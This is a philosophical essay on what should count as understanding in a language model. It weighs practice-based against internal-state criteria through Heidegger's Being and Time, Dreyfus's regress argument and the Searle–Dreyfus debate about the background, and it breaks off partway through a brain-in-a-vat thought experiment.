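# Social practice or internal states: what should count as understanding in a language model

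## What it means to say that a language model understands

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text, and the familiar AI assistants are all built around one. People say that an assistant understood a question, misunderstood a contract or has no understanding of grief, just as they would of a person. Philosophers have long debated whether such sentences are ever literally true, and computer scientists now debate it too. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Models have changed a great deal since then, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) the field "remains deeply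 divided".

Some of the disagreement over whether language models understand is about facts about the models, but much of it is about what should count as understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding* places both Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein in a philosophical tradition that ties understanding to a shared way of life. The rival view ties it to what goes on inside the system.

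### How a language model works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the predictions. The resulting model continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly, so developers then train it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers, which changes the same weights. The weights stay fixed when the model is in use. The software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network is usually part of a product that supplies it with standing instructions and the conversation history,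 and often with a search engine or other tools.

Some critics argue that a system that predicts tokens cannot also understand. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. These critics treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what it does, and they overlook later training, which has other objectives. Researchers have to study the trained network to find out what it can do, but that doesn't settle what they should look for.

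### The system and its target

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, propose writing every attribution of understanding as "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target. Specifying S is useful because people who argue about "ChatGPT" often have different systems in mind.

Someone who says that a language model understands may be talking about the bare network. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines a simple question-answering program that correctly replies that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He argues that the network inside it only models which words tend to follow which, and that crediting the network with a belief about Africa is a category mistake. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole program has such a belief, though the answer is still no for a program this simple. He leaves open the possibility that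 richer systems do have beliefs.

S may also be a model with tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If we ask whether GeneGPT understands genomics and take S to be the network alone, then the 0.83 is the score of a larger system, the network with its tools.

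S may also include the people who use the model. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, physicians who could consult GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own beat that same control group by 16 points, so it also did better than the physicians who could consult it. A later trial used the same cases and scoring, but physician and model each assessed the case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy was between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for physicians with conventional resources. Anyone who attributes diagnostic understanding to "the physician with the model" would therefore have to specify how the two work together.

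Even "the model" is ambiguous. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish the model in the abstract (an architecture and its weights) from the hardware that runs it, and both from the model as it runs in a single conversation. They also consider the whole thread of a conversation in which the provider switches models midway, and the persona that the model adopts. The hardware is a poor candidate for what understands, since one conversation may pass through servers in several places and one server handles many conversations at once. The abstract model behaves very differently from one context to the next and does not change during a conversation. This last point matters most when T is a person. If someone says that an assistant has come to understand her, its weights have not changed, so whatever the system has picked up about her is in the text of the conversation or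 in a store that the product keeps.

T needs the same care, because it may be a word, a language, a subject or a person. Chen and colleagues suggest that different targets may call for different notions of understanding. Understanding a programming language, for example, may be quite different from understanding a patient. Evidence that a system understands a narrow T also doesn't establish that it understands a broader one, though people are tempted to infer this. If a program predicts well how things fall in a vacuum, that is some evidence that it understands falling in a vacuum, but the claim that it understands gravity needs further support.

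### Truth and evidence

Even once S and T are fixed, it is easy to confuse what would make the attribution true with what would only give someone reason to believe it. From here on, we say that the first *constitutes* understanding and the second *indicates* it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of observed falls. EQUATION calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observed falls. Two imaginary scientists disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because she thinks the score is at least part of what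 understanding is. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding and chooses EQUATION, because it captures something about why objects fall the distances they do. Both scientists know the same facts about the programs, and more testing would not settle their disagreement.

High scores can be misleading in practice too. Mitchell and Krakauer recount the case of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. The task was to choose which of two statements fitted an argument, but single words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When researchers rewrote the items to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Anyone who had treated the first score as evidence of understanding could withdraw that conclusion, whereas someone who held that the score constituted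 understanding would have to say that BERT had understood arguments until the researchers changed the test.

An exam can be good evidence about people but poor evidence about machines. Chen and colleagues mention that GPT-4 scored within the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam. The examiners care about legal knowledge and the ability to handle new cases. A law student with a high mark usually has both, but we cannot assume that a language model with the same mark does.

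### Models, abilities, history and experience

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two families. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties, while on *ability-based* accounts it consists in what the system can do, however it does it. Either kind of account can rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP, the first because only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and the second because EQUATION can also answer for times missing from the table, where LOOK-UP fails. Someone who holds an ability-based account therefore need not agree with Dr Benchmark, since an ability covers more cases than any one test of it.

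Each kind of account has a persistent problem. Those who favour model-based accounts have to say which internal properties matter, and having those properties cannot be enough if they don't affect what the system does. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that he understands the law. Defenders of ability-based accounts have to infer a general ability from a finite number of successes, and the natural way to justify that inference is to look inside the system.

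A theorist may add to either family a requirement about history, which Chen and colleagues call etiological. The model or ability must have come about through the right causal connection with T. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met another woman, also called Alex, who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If it seems right to say that the system understands the first woman but not the second, the reason must be its history, because nothing inside the system and nothing it can do distinguishes them. A theorist may also require experience. Mitchell and Krakauer report the argument that a language model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one, whereas understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a sensation. This requirement is hard to apply because researchers have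 no accepted measure of experience, and it does not readily settle how to judge LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

### The two criteria

The dispute between social practice and internal states can now be put exactly.

- **Practice-based criterion:** S understands T only if S is embedded in shared human practices in the right way.
- **Internal-state criterion:** S understands T if S has the right representations or processes inside it.

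Millière and Buckner give two conditions for representation on which theories of content have largely converged. A state represents a feature only if it reliably carries information about that feature and the system uses that information. The state must also be able to misrepresent, which most theories explain by saying that evolution or learning gave it the function of tracking the feature. For example, a network's state for "plural subject" should occur when the subject of a sentence is plural, should affect which verb the network produces, and should count as mistaken when it occurs with a singular subject. Representing something is not enough for understanding it. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) requires an adequate internal model of the target that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction.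 The stable connection and reliable prediction involve the world outside the system, so an internal-state theorist need not claim that everything relevant to understanding lies inside it.

The practice-based criterion makes a proper place in a social practice necessary for understanding, while the internal-state criterion makes the right internal states sufficient. The two therefore conflict only over a system that has the right internal states but no proper place in any practice. Many people suspect that language models are, or soon will be, such systems. Defenders who treat either condition as both necessary and sufficient face further disputes.

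The practice-based criterion differs from any test of performance. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, calls his version "not behavioral but positional". His criterion is whether the system has a place in a practice in which others can challenge its claims and penalise its failures. Chen and colleagues classify Wittgenstein's view of understanding as an ability view because of his idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use: a person understands "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts. This classification captures his refusal to look for understanding in the head, but it leaves out the need for a place in a practice.

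The result of a test depends on how a system responds to its inputs, but whether the system belongs to a practice also depends on its relations with people, including what they may demand of it. So two systems could give the same answers to every question while only one of them belonged to the practice. Similarly, actors who recite marriage vows perfectly on stage do not become married, while a couple who stumble over their vows at their wedding do. A machine that looked up a stored reply to every possible conversation, as in a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, could pass a test of conversation without belonging to any practice.

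An opponent will say that understanding, unlike marriage, is not a status, and this is the main point of disagreement. The argument shows what kind of criterion this is, but not that the criterion is correct.

Fenoglio also claims that no behavioural evidence can satisfy a positional criterion. This is right in that behaviour does not constitute a position, but too strong if it means that behaviour can never indicate one. People often learn from a newcomer's behaviour over some months that she has become one of them. The inference is weaker for a machine, for the same reason that a bar exam result is weaker evidence about GPT-4 than about a law student.

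### Four ways of being embedded in a practice

"Embedded in the right way" covers at least four conditions, and writers on both sides slide between them.

A system may be *formed by* a practice. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) claims that language models "do" language without understanding it, because training has captured human practices in them. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) calls the training corpus a model's "textual embodiment". Every model trained on human writing is formed by human practices to some degree, but so would be a look-up table compiled from transcripts of human conversation. A practice-based criterion that excludes the table must therefore require more than formation.

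*Taking part* requires more, though how much more is open. On a thin reading, a system takes part if people treat its outputs as contributions and respond to them. Fenoglio accepts that language models take part in this sense, drawing on the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Elena Esposito, for whom communication is complete when the receiver interprets what was said. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise describe ChatGPT as an interlocutor without autonomous agency. Birhane and McGann offer a thicker reading. As *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) summarises their account, participation places language within an activity that more than one participant regulates.

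The third condition is to be *held to the norms* of the practice. A participant who meets it has what philosophers call normative standing, which means that it and the other participants can hold each other to what they say. Fenoglio denies that language models have this, however capable they become, because only people judge the outputs and answer for them. When an assistant gives the wrong dose of a drug, the patient's family may pursue the hospital or the company, but they do not expect the model to make amends.

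Finally, a participant may have *something at stake*. The philosopher John Haugeland called this "giving a damn", and *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) presents it, along with taking responsibility, as necessary for understanding. Birhane and McGann call it precariousness, meaning that the agent and the interaction may not be able to continue, and that this matters to the agent.

People can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. A scholar of Sumerian has been shaped by a practice she can never take part in. Small children join in conversation well before anyone holds them to their promises. A courtroom interpreter is accountable for every word she translates but may have no stake in the verdict, while a defendant who doesn't speak the court's language has a great deal at stake but cannot follow the proceedings. The interpreter plainly understands what she translates, which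 is a problem for the view that understanding requires a stake in the matter at hand. The condition is more plausible if it requires only that some things matter to her, such as her professional reputation.

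## Heidegger's account of understanding as familiarity with a shared world

The idea that a being can understand only if something is at stake for it comes largely from *Being and Time* (1927), by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In it, Heidegger investigates what it means for anything to be. He starts with the human being, the one kind of entity that already has some grasp of this question, and calls it Dasein, an ordinary German word for existence. Gin (2017), in *Agent-Relative Knowledge in Heidegger*, explains that Heidegger planned six divisions and published only two, which is why most of the book analyzes human life. Later defenders of a practice-based criterion took their account of understanding from this analysis.

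### The hammer and what it is for

In section 15 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that we first encounter things as equipment for tasks such as writing, sewing, travelling or measuring. This reverses the order philosophers have often assumed, in which people first perceive objects, with their shapes and weights, and then work out what to do with them. An item of equipment is what it is only together with other items, as a pen is with ink, paper and a desk. Similarly, we take in a room as a place to live before we notice the individual things in it.

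Heidegger's main example is a hammer. A carpenter who is hammering well pays little attention to the hammer because she is busy with the thing she is making. Heidegger calls the hammer in use *ready-to-hand*, in contrast to the *present-at-hand*, a mere object with properties that we can observe and measure. We could not find the hammer's readiness-to-hand by inspecting its shape, however carefully we looked. Heidegger thinks the carpenter still has a kind of sight, which he calls *circumspection*, that guides her handling of the tool and fits it to the job.

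Section 16 describes what happens when the work stalls because the hammer breaks or is missing, or because something else is in the way. The carpenter then notices what the hammer was for, and with it the nails, the boards and the rest of the workshop. Heidegger thinks she was relying on these connections all along and that the breakdown only draws her attention to them.

In section 18 Heidegger follows the connections to their end. The hammer is for hammering, the hammering is for fastening something, the fastening is for protection against bad weather, and the protection is for the sake of giving people shelter. He calls each of these links an *involvement*. The series ends with shelter because living in shelter is a way for someone to be, not another tool. Heidegger calls this kind of end point a *for-the-sake-of-which*. The carpenter may also be hammering for the sake of being a good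 tradeswoman, or a mother who looks after her family. A hammer has a purpose only because people have ends like these.

Heidegger calls the whole network of these relations *significance*. It structures a *world*, which for him is the setting in which someone lives, not the sum of all objects. A person understands her world by being familiar with it, whether or not she could describe it. Later writers call this taken-for-granted familiarity with things, people and purposes *the background*. Heidegger adds that the meanings of words also depend on significance, so on his account nobody could have language first and acquire a world from it.

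### An ability to be someone

Heidegger gives his general account of understanding in Section 31. He begins with an ordinary use of the word, in which understanding a thing means being able to manage it or being a match for it, as a carpenter understands timber. But he claims that a person's competence is, at bottom, in existing, which means living as someone or other. To understand is to be able to take up possible ways of living, and he calls taking them up *projection*.

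The carpenter takes up the possibility of being a carpenter when she sharpens her chisels or quotes for a job. She need not have a plan or be thinking about this possibility. Heidegger even claims that if she made it an object of thought, she would turn it from a possibility into a given fact. Her choice is also limited, because she already finds herself in a particular situation and has let other possibilities go by.

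Scholars disagree about how well the ordinary sense of "understanding" captures what Heidegger means by it. Hubert Dreyfus (1991), in *Being-in-the-World*, a commentary on the first division of *Being and Time*, takes understanding to be practical know-how. Moran (2018), reviewing *From Conventionalism to Social Authenticity*, credits Dreyfus with much of the interest that analytic philosophers and cognitive scientists now take in Heidegger. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, thinks such readings miss Heidegger's point. According to Hooke, Heidegger mentions the familiar sense of "being able to manage something" only to point to what it presupposes, which is a person's understanding of her own being.

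The text gives some support to both readings. Heidegger still speaks of competence, which fits Dreyfus's reading, but he means competence in existing, which is more than skill with tools. A robot arm could drive nails perfectly without trying to be anyone. Gin's reading combines the two. He holds that a carpenter absorbed in her work understands who she is through her grasp of the things around her, without needing any beliefs about herself, even unconscious ones. Her skill with the hammer is then part of how she understands herself, but only because she is using that skill to be someone.

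### Describing the hammer

If the carpenter already understands the hammer in using it, then explicit thought about the hammer comes later. In section 32 Heidegger describes interpretation as working out what a person already understands. We take something *as* a hammer, a table or a door from the start, rather than first perceiving a bare thing and then attaching a use to it. It takes some effort to stare at an object without taking it as anything, and Heidegger regards such staring as no longer understanding the object.

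Interpretation therefore always presupposes some understanding of the thing being interpreted, which looks like circular reasoning. Heidegger thinks it would be a mistake to try to escape this circle. He thinks an interpreter should instead make sure her starting assumptions come from the things themselves and not from popular opinion.

Section 33 applies this to assertions. While working, the carpenter may call out "Too heavy!" or silently swap the hammer for another, and Heidegger counts even the silent swap as interpretation. She has noticed that the hammer is too heavy for this job. A logician who analyses the sentence "The hammer is heavy" finds only a thing with a property. The sentence still presents something as something, but it no longer connects the hammer with the nails, the boards and the person doing the work. Heidegger concludes that assertion is a derivative form of interpretation.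 He finds many cases between workshop talk and theoretical statements, such as reports and stories, and he thinks we distort these if we treat them as theory.

Heidegger's account allows that people can understand many things they have only heard about. A speaker who makes an assertion lets others share in what she points out, even when it is too far away for them to see. Hearsay is still about the thing itself, he says, although the thing may become obscure as people pass the story on. But he assumes that speaker and hearer both already live in a world. He does not consider what someone who had only hearsay would understand, and many critics describe a language model as being in that position.

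### Other people and the "anyone"

Heidegger thinks that the carpenter's tools involve other people even if the carpenter works alone. A shoemaker works with someone's foot in mind and with leather from an animal that someone else raised. In section 26 Heidegger calls this relation to others *being-with*. He thinks empathy is possible only for someone who already lives with others, so he rejects the view that each of us starts out alone and reaches other minds through empathy. Even a hermit who thinks she needs nobody has being-with as part of the way she exists.

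Section 27 describes the form this shared life usually takes. Heidegger calls it *das Man*, from the German pronoun for "one", as in "one doesn't do that". His English translators write "the 'they'", and others write "the anyone". We enjoy ourselves as one does, and we are shocked by what one finds shocking. No particular person sets these norms, and the anyone is not the sum of all people. Heidegger also claims that the anyone articulates the network of significance. Our carpenter holds a hammer as one holds a hammer, and she shares the common idea of what a decent house needs.

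Heidegger's tone is hostile in much of the section. He writes of a dictatorship under which people treat everything as average and familiar and no longer answer for their own judgments. Yet he also calls the anyone an *existentiale*, a basic structure of human existence, and says it belongs to our "positive constitution".

### Dreyfus's regress argument

Heidegger describes our familiarity with the world but offers little argument against the claim that this familiarity is really a large stock of unconscious beliefs and rules. Dreyfus supplied an argument, which owes a good deal to Wittgenstein. *Hubert Dreyfus*, the University of California Academic Senate's obituary, notes that his reading of Heidegger was his own and drew on American pragmatism and Wittgenstein. The argument has five steps.

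1. An explicit rule guides someone only if she has a sense of what is relevant in the situation.
2. A further rule about what is relevant needs the same sense in turn, so adding rules only repeats the problem.
3. People do act sensibly, so the regress must end, and it ends in skills that they do not represent.
4. People acquire these skills, and have them corrected, in shared practices.
5. So understanding depends on shared practices.

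Dreyfus used the early steps against artificial-intelligence programs based on explicit rules. His larger aim concerned intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. In *Rules, regression and the 'background'*, McManus (2008) describes him as proposing that we can make sense of intentionality only if we recognise such a background.

The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) uses a chair as its example for the first step. Someone painting a chair will divide it into different parts than someone shipping it. A chair is also hard to define by its parts or its use, since beanbag chairs have no legs and people also sit on bicycle seats. Similarly, the instruction "If the hammer is too heavy, take a lighter one" is useful only to a carpenter who can tell what is too heavy for this nail, this board and her own tired arm.

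The first step isn't true of every rule, however. In Dreyfus's own account of how adults learn a skill, beginners start with rules about features they can recognise without experience, and they apply them much as a computer follows a program. These rules work because an instructor has already decided which features matter. The step is therefore reliable only in open-ended situations where nobody has done this, though much of ordinary life is like that.

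Someone might respond to the hammer example by adding a second rule for how heavy is too heavy, based on the size of the nail and the hardness of the wood. The carpenter would then have to know when these things matter and when something else does, such as a baby asleep next door. This version of Wittgenstein's regress of rules is a good argument against the idea that she consults a rule at every stage, but not against every mechanism whose workings we could describe with rules. The regress can end in a physical process, as it does in a pocket calculator, whose circuits carry out the steps of addition without looking up a rule for applying the rules.

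Dreyfus would agree that the regress ends in something other than a rule, but for him it ends in skill. A review of his essay collection *Background Practices* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his remarks on child-rearing. Children pick up a disposition to act in certain ways in certain situations, and it lies in their bodily skills, not their beliefs. Dreyfus calls it "too embodied to be made explicit in terms of rules".

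The claim that a skill is not represented can mean either that the carpenter could not state what she knows or that nothing inside her stands for it. The regress supports only the first claim. A state of her nervous system could stand for the weight of the hammer, sometimes wrongly, and steer her arm without her ever consulting it. Dreyfus knew that his opponents would appeal to tacit rules and beliefs. His second reason for rejecting these was that people absorbed in their work, he thought, simply respond to the situation and have no experience of representing it. This is good evidence about what the carpenter experiences, but it only weakly supports a conclusion about her brain.

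Defenders of the internal-state criterion can therefore accept that explicit understanding rests on skills that nobody can fully state, if they add that these skills consist in internal representations. One can also deny that the skills involve representations and still locate them in the individual. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) reports that John Searle defined the background as a set of mental capacities that do not represent anything.

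Much of the fourth step is true. A child learns how long she may look at a stranger on a bus, though probably nobody tells her how many seconds. She looks too long, the stranger frowns or her father nudges her, and after a while she gets it right. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the outcome as knowing how to react appropriately, rather than knowing that a way of acting agrees with a principle. But babies learn to grasp and crawl largely by trying, and a carpenter gets much of her feel for the hammer from bending nails. Other people do more to shape her sense of what is worth building and when a door is good enough to hang.

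### From learning in a practice to depending on it

A practice-based criterion needs the last step, which does not follow from the others. A swimmer's ability depends on her teacher in that the teacher helped her acquire it, but she can still swim after the teacher has died. Someone who acquires an ability in a practice may likewise keep it after the practice ends. Suppose that an epidemic kills everyone in a remote village except the carpenter. She can still choose timber, drive nails and see that a roof is going to leak. If her understanding had consisted in the village's practice, it would have ended with the village, which is hard to believe.

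Someone might reply that she still belongs to the practice as its last member, because she holds herself to its standards when she planes a board nobody will see. That is reasonable, but her membership now depends on something within her, and a defender of the internal-state criterion will say that this was what mattered all along.

Dreyfus needs a further premise to get from the history of a skill to what the skill consists in, namely that shared practices settle what counts as doing something correctly. This is very plausible for some activities, such as greeting, which nobody could get right or wrong if people did not greet one another. It is less plausible for driving nails, since a nail goes in straight or bends regardless of what other people think. Heidegger could answer that a bent nail is a failure only for people who want something to hold, but one person with that purpose seems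 to be enough to make it a failure.

Even with the further premise, the regress argument doesn't establish the practice-based criterion. It shows that a practice of greeting must exist for anyone to understand a greeting, but not that everyone who understands the greeting must take part in the practice. An anthropologist may know exactly what a greeting between two elders means although she could never properly give or receive it. A practice-based criterion has to deny that she understands the greeting, count her observation as taking part, or explain why she is a special case. The obvious explanation is that she takes part in greetings at home and understands the elders by comparison. That is a substantial claim about how people come to understand foreign customs, and the regress argument doesn't support it.

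### How social is the account?

Dreyfus finds support for the stronger conclusion in section 27 of *Being and Time*. Christensen (2013) quotes him as calling the anyone the source of "all significance and intelligibility" and the point where explanations of intelligibility end. If that is right, nothing more basic than public norms could make things intelligible to someone who did not share them.

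Frederick Olafson attacked this approach to Heidegger in the journal *Inquiry* in 1994, and Taylor Carman defended it there the same year. Dreyfus joined the debate in 1995. Olafson took the anyone to be a distorted way of living with others. Carman, whose reading is closer to Wittgenstein, took it to be the body of social norms that makes everyday life intelligible. Both men agreed that Heidegger's remarks about the anyone are inconsistent, and each admitted that the other's reading was possible. Dreyfus complained that neither took the other's account seriously, and asked how to choose between them.

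Two of Heidegger's claims seem to conflict. He holds that the anyone is a necessary feature of human existence, but also that people need not always live as it prescribes, since they can live authentically, in a way they have taken hold of for themselves. According to *Individual And Community In Early Heidegger*, Dreyfus would give up the second claim and Olafson the first. The article keeps both by distinguishing the anyone from the "Man-self". The anyone is a field of possibilities that, like the world and death, is always there, while the Man-self is one way of living, which a person can leave behind.

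This seems the best of the proposals, because the text contains strong evidence against each of the others. Christensen points out that treating the anyone as a mere corruption contradicts Heidegger's plain statement that it is an existentiale. Heidegger adds that an authentic person has modified the anyone rather than detached herself from it. On the other hand, he says that when a person discovers the world in her own way, she clears away concealments, which would be an odd description if those concealments were the source of everything that made sense to her.

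This dispute matters less for a criterion of understanding than one might expect, because Heidegger's account is already social in section 26, where he says that our openness to other people helps to make up significance. Olafson's reading of the anyone does not change this. But this openness is part of being-with, which is a feature of how a person exists. She keeps it when she is alone, so it does not require her to belong currently to any practice, and even the last carpenter in the village would have it.

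Section 27 also gives little support for requiring normative standing. Heidegger complains there that the anyone takes accountability away. When people do something because "one does it", no one in particular has to vouch for it. Philosophers who want to include mutual accountability in their criterion have to argue for it on other grounds.

### A description of people and not a test for machines

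Heidegger describes human existence and offers no test for whether a machine understands. When he remarks in section 18 that the relations between a hammer, its use and the people it serves "resist any sort of mathematical functionalization", he is warning philosophers against replacing the phenomenon with a formal system of relations. It doesn't follow that a computer, or any other system whose parts obey mathematical laws, cannot be familiar with hammers, since a human brain may well be such a system.

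In section 32 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger writes that only Dasein can be meaningful or meaningless. He has just defined meaning as a structure of Dasein, so the remark excludes machines only if no machine could be Dasein. Anyone who uses it to show that machines do not understand is assuming what they need to prove.

To derive a criterion from the book, later authors had to add the premise that what Heidegger found in human understanding is necessary for all understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Understanding* uses his concepts of the world and the anyone, along with Dreyfus's reflections, to assess rule-based programs and neural networks. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) apply sections 15 to 18 of the book directly to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They see a resemblance between the web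 of involvements and the relations that a transformer computes among tokens. But they argue that the tokens refer only to other tokens, and that the network has none of the mood or care that steadies human understanding.

Ackermann and Emanuilov infer that such models are bound to produce fluent falsehoods. In their example, a model asked what Aristotle learned from Galileo explains the influence at length, although Galileo lived many centuries after Aristotle. They admit that the leading models are now less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to further training and added checks, which they say hide the underlying fault. If a model with the fault can give either the right or the wrong answer, the example is poor evidence that the fault exists. It is also unclear why explaining the error requires Heidegger, since a model that had learned too little about dates would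 make it too.

Hooke has a different worry about basing a criterion on Dreyfus's reading. If understanding is skilful action in pursuit of goals, then a skilful enough machine would understand, and Hooke thinks AI may well become that skilful. He would rather tie understanding to a being's grasp of its own existence. This is closer to the text of section 31 but much harder to apply to a machine, because Heidegger never explains how an observer could tell that something has such a grasp.

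## Whether the background lies in practices, in the brain or in personal commitment

Dreyfus and his Berkeley colleague John Searle both concluded that explicit thought needs a background, Searle by studying literal meaning. For a while they read each other's papers and held joint seminars, but they soon disagreed about what the background is. Searle took it to be a set of capacities in each person's brain, while Dreyfus thought it was inseparable from the world in which people act. John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, argued that understanding also requires a being that cares who it is.

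Where the background lies affects which criterion of understanding it supports. A defender of the internal-state criterion can accept Searle's background without giving anything up. Dreyfus's background would put part of understanding outside the system. It is not obvious at first which criterion Haugeland's view supports.

### Searle's capacities in the brain

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argues that a sentence has definite *conditions of satisfaction*, meaning what would make it true or what would count as obeying it, only in combination with abilities that people bring to it, which he calls the Background. His example is the word "cut", which has the same literal meaning in "Sam cut the grass" and "Sally cut the cake", since we can sensibly speak of one device that cuts grass, cake, cloth and skin. But that meaning does not determine which tool to use. Someone who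 is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has not done what the speaker asked, and neither has someone who is told to cut the cake and runs a lawn mower over it.

More words would not remove the need for the background. When Searle orders a steak with fried potatoes, he takes for granted that the waiter will not encase it in concrete or deliver it to his office. He could add words to rule these out, but the list would never end, and each addition could itself be misinterpreted, which is the same regress that arises with rules.

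Searle considers an objection suggested to him by the philosopher François Recanati, who does not hold it himself. Perhaps the man who used a lawn mower on the cake really did cut it, and we are surprised only because we expect people to cut cakes differently. On this view "Cut the mountain" is intelligible, and the right response is to ask how. Searle replies that even the plainest use of "cut" assumes that some things are solid and that tools can get through them. He denies that this assumption about tools is part of the word's meaning, because the meaning stayed the same when laser cutters arrived. An opponent who says that "cut" always meant something general enough to cover lasers would still have to explain why hearers think of a mower for grass and a knife for cake. If she appeals to their expectations rather than their capacities, her explanation still depends on something in the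 hearers.

Searle denies that the Background consists of beliefs. He tells of a visiting philosopher who doubted the idea until a small earthquake struck Berkeley. The visitor realised that he had relied on the ground staying still without ever having believed, or even supposed, that it would. Similarly, a man who leans on his desk cannot consistently deny that objects are solid, although he may never have formed an opinion on the matter.

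In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle pictured the mind as an inventory of mental states, some conscious and some unconscious. Its beliefs and desires formed a Network, each depending on many others, and the Network depended on the Background. By 1992 he had abandoned the inventory. He thinks that when we say a sleeping man believes Bush is president and knows the rules of French grammar, the man's brain contains only neurons arranged so that he can think and speak accordingly when he wakes. The unconscious part of the Network therefore becomes part of the Background. Searle holds that both are capacities of the brain and writes that "all my mental life is lodged in the brain."

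Searle holds that some of the Background is common to all human beings and some belongs to local cultural practices. A modern reader of Proust may find a dinner party in the novel puzzling, but she can take it for granted that the guests do not stuff the food in their ears. Practices shape what people can do and explain why people differ, but on Searle's account the resulting capacities are still in their heads.

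Searle's view is stricter than most internal-state criteria because it requires more than an internal mechanism that produces the right behaviour. He thinks an unconscious state of the brain is a mental state only if it can cause conscious states. He imagines a "zombie" that seeks water without any consciousness, and argues that nothing about it could determine whether it wants water under the description "water" or "H₂O". A machine without consciousness would therefore have no beliefs or desires for a background to support. Searle reaches a similar conclusion about computer programs in his Chinese Room argument.

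### Dreyfus's reply

The dispute between Searle and Dreyfus began with action. According to Masís (2019), in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, Searle held that to act is to move one's body and to experience the movement as caused by one's intention. Dreyfus thought this was a poor description of a boxer or tennis player absorbed in a match, who feels the situation drawing the action out of them and has no separate experience of causing it. As such people improve, he thought, they see finer differences between situations, each calling for a slightly different response, rather than storing representations and adding them to what they see. If Dreyfus is right, it will be hard to divide a skill into an inner part and a setting in which that part happens to operate.

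Dreyfus and Searle disagreed about whether people in a lift act intentionally when they shift to a comfortable distance from one another. Dreyfus held that they have no intention to move and are only easing a tension. Searle replied that they clearly move intentionally, even if they had no plan and did not notice, since the movement is nothing like the contractions of the gut. He also complained that Dreyfus had misread his analysis, which concerned the logical structure of action. Agents need not experience that structure, and Searle regarded the study of experience as only the first step in analysing it. Dreyfus answered that Searle's account fits deliberate activities, such as lecturing or writing philosophy, better than it fits finding one's way about.

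Searle has the stronger argument about the lift. An action can have an aim that the agent does not have in mind, and Dreyfus himself spoke of purposive action without a purpose. But accepting this point doesn't show where the background is. Neither does a player's sense of being drawn by the ball, since such experiences are weak evidence about the brain.

Dreyfus objected to Searle's placing the capacities in the head and insisted that they belong to the body. He later went further and described the background as a kind of being that is neither natural nor constructed by the mind, and that depends on active, social people already at home in a world. He also claimed that it works only while nobody attends to it, so anyone who makes it explicit is no longer examining the background itself. Masís agrees with Dreyfus that practical familiarity comes before theory but thinks this last claim makes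 the background mysterious. Heidegger himself described the structure of the world at length, and people could hardly cope with something wholly obscure. Searle answered that we can study the Background by using the Background, just as we study the eye by using our eyes.

If nobody could say anything about the background without losing sight of it, nobody could check whether a system had it. A practice-based criterion of understanding therefore needs Masís's version, in which the background is difficult but possible to describe.

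### The carpenter's brain in a vat

Suppose surgeons remove the carpenter's brain and keep it alive in a vat with all its dispositions intact. A computer reads the signals that would have gone to her muscles and returns those her eyes and hands would have sent. It seems to her that she is planing a board for a neighbour's door. The last carpenter in the plague village had lost only the other people, but this one has also lost her body, her tools and her timber.

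On Searle's account, she has lost none of her Background, because it consisted of capacities of her brain, which are unchanged. She still knows which boards will warp and understands the order "Cut this to length" as she always did. Many of her beliefs are now false, including the belief that she is holding a plane, but false beliefs need a background as much as true ones do.

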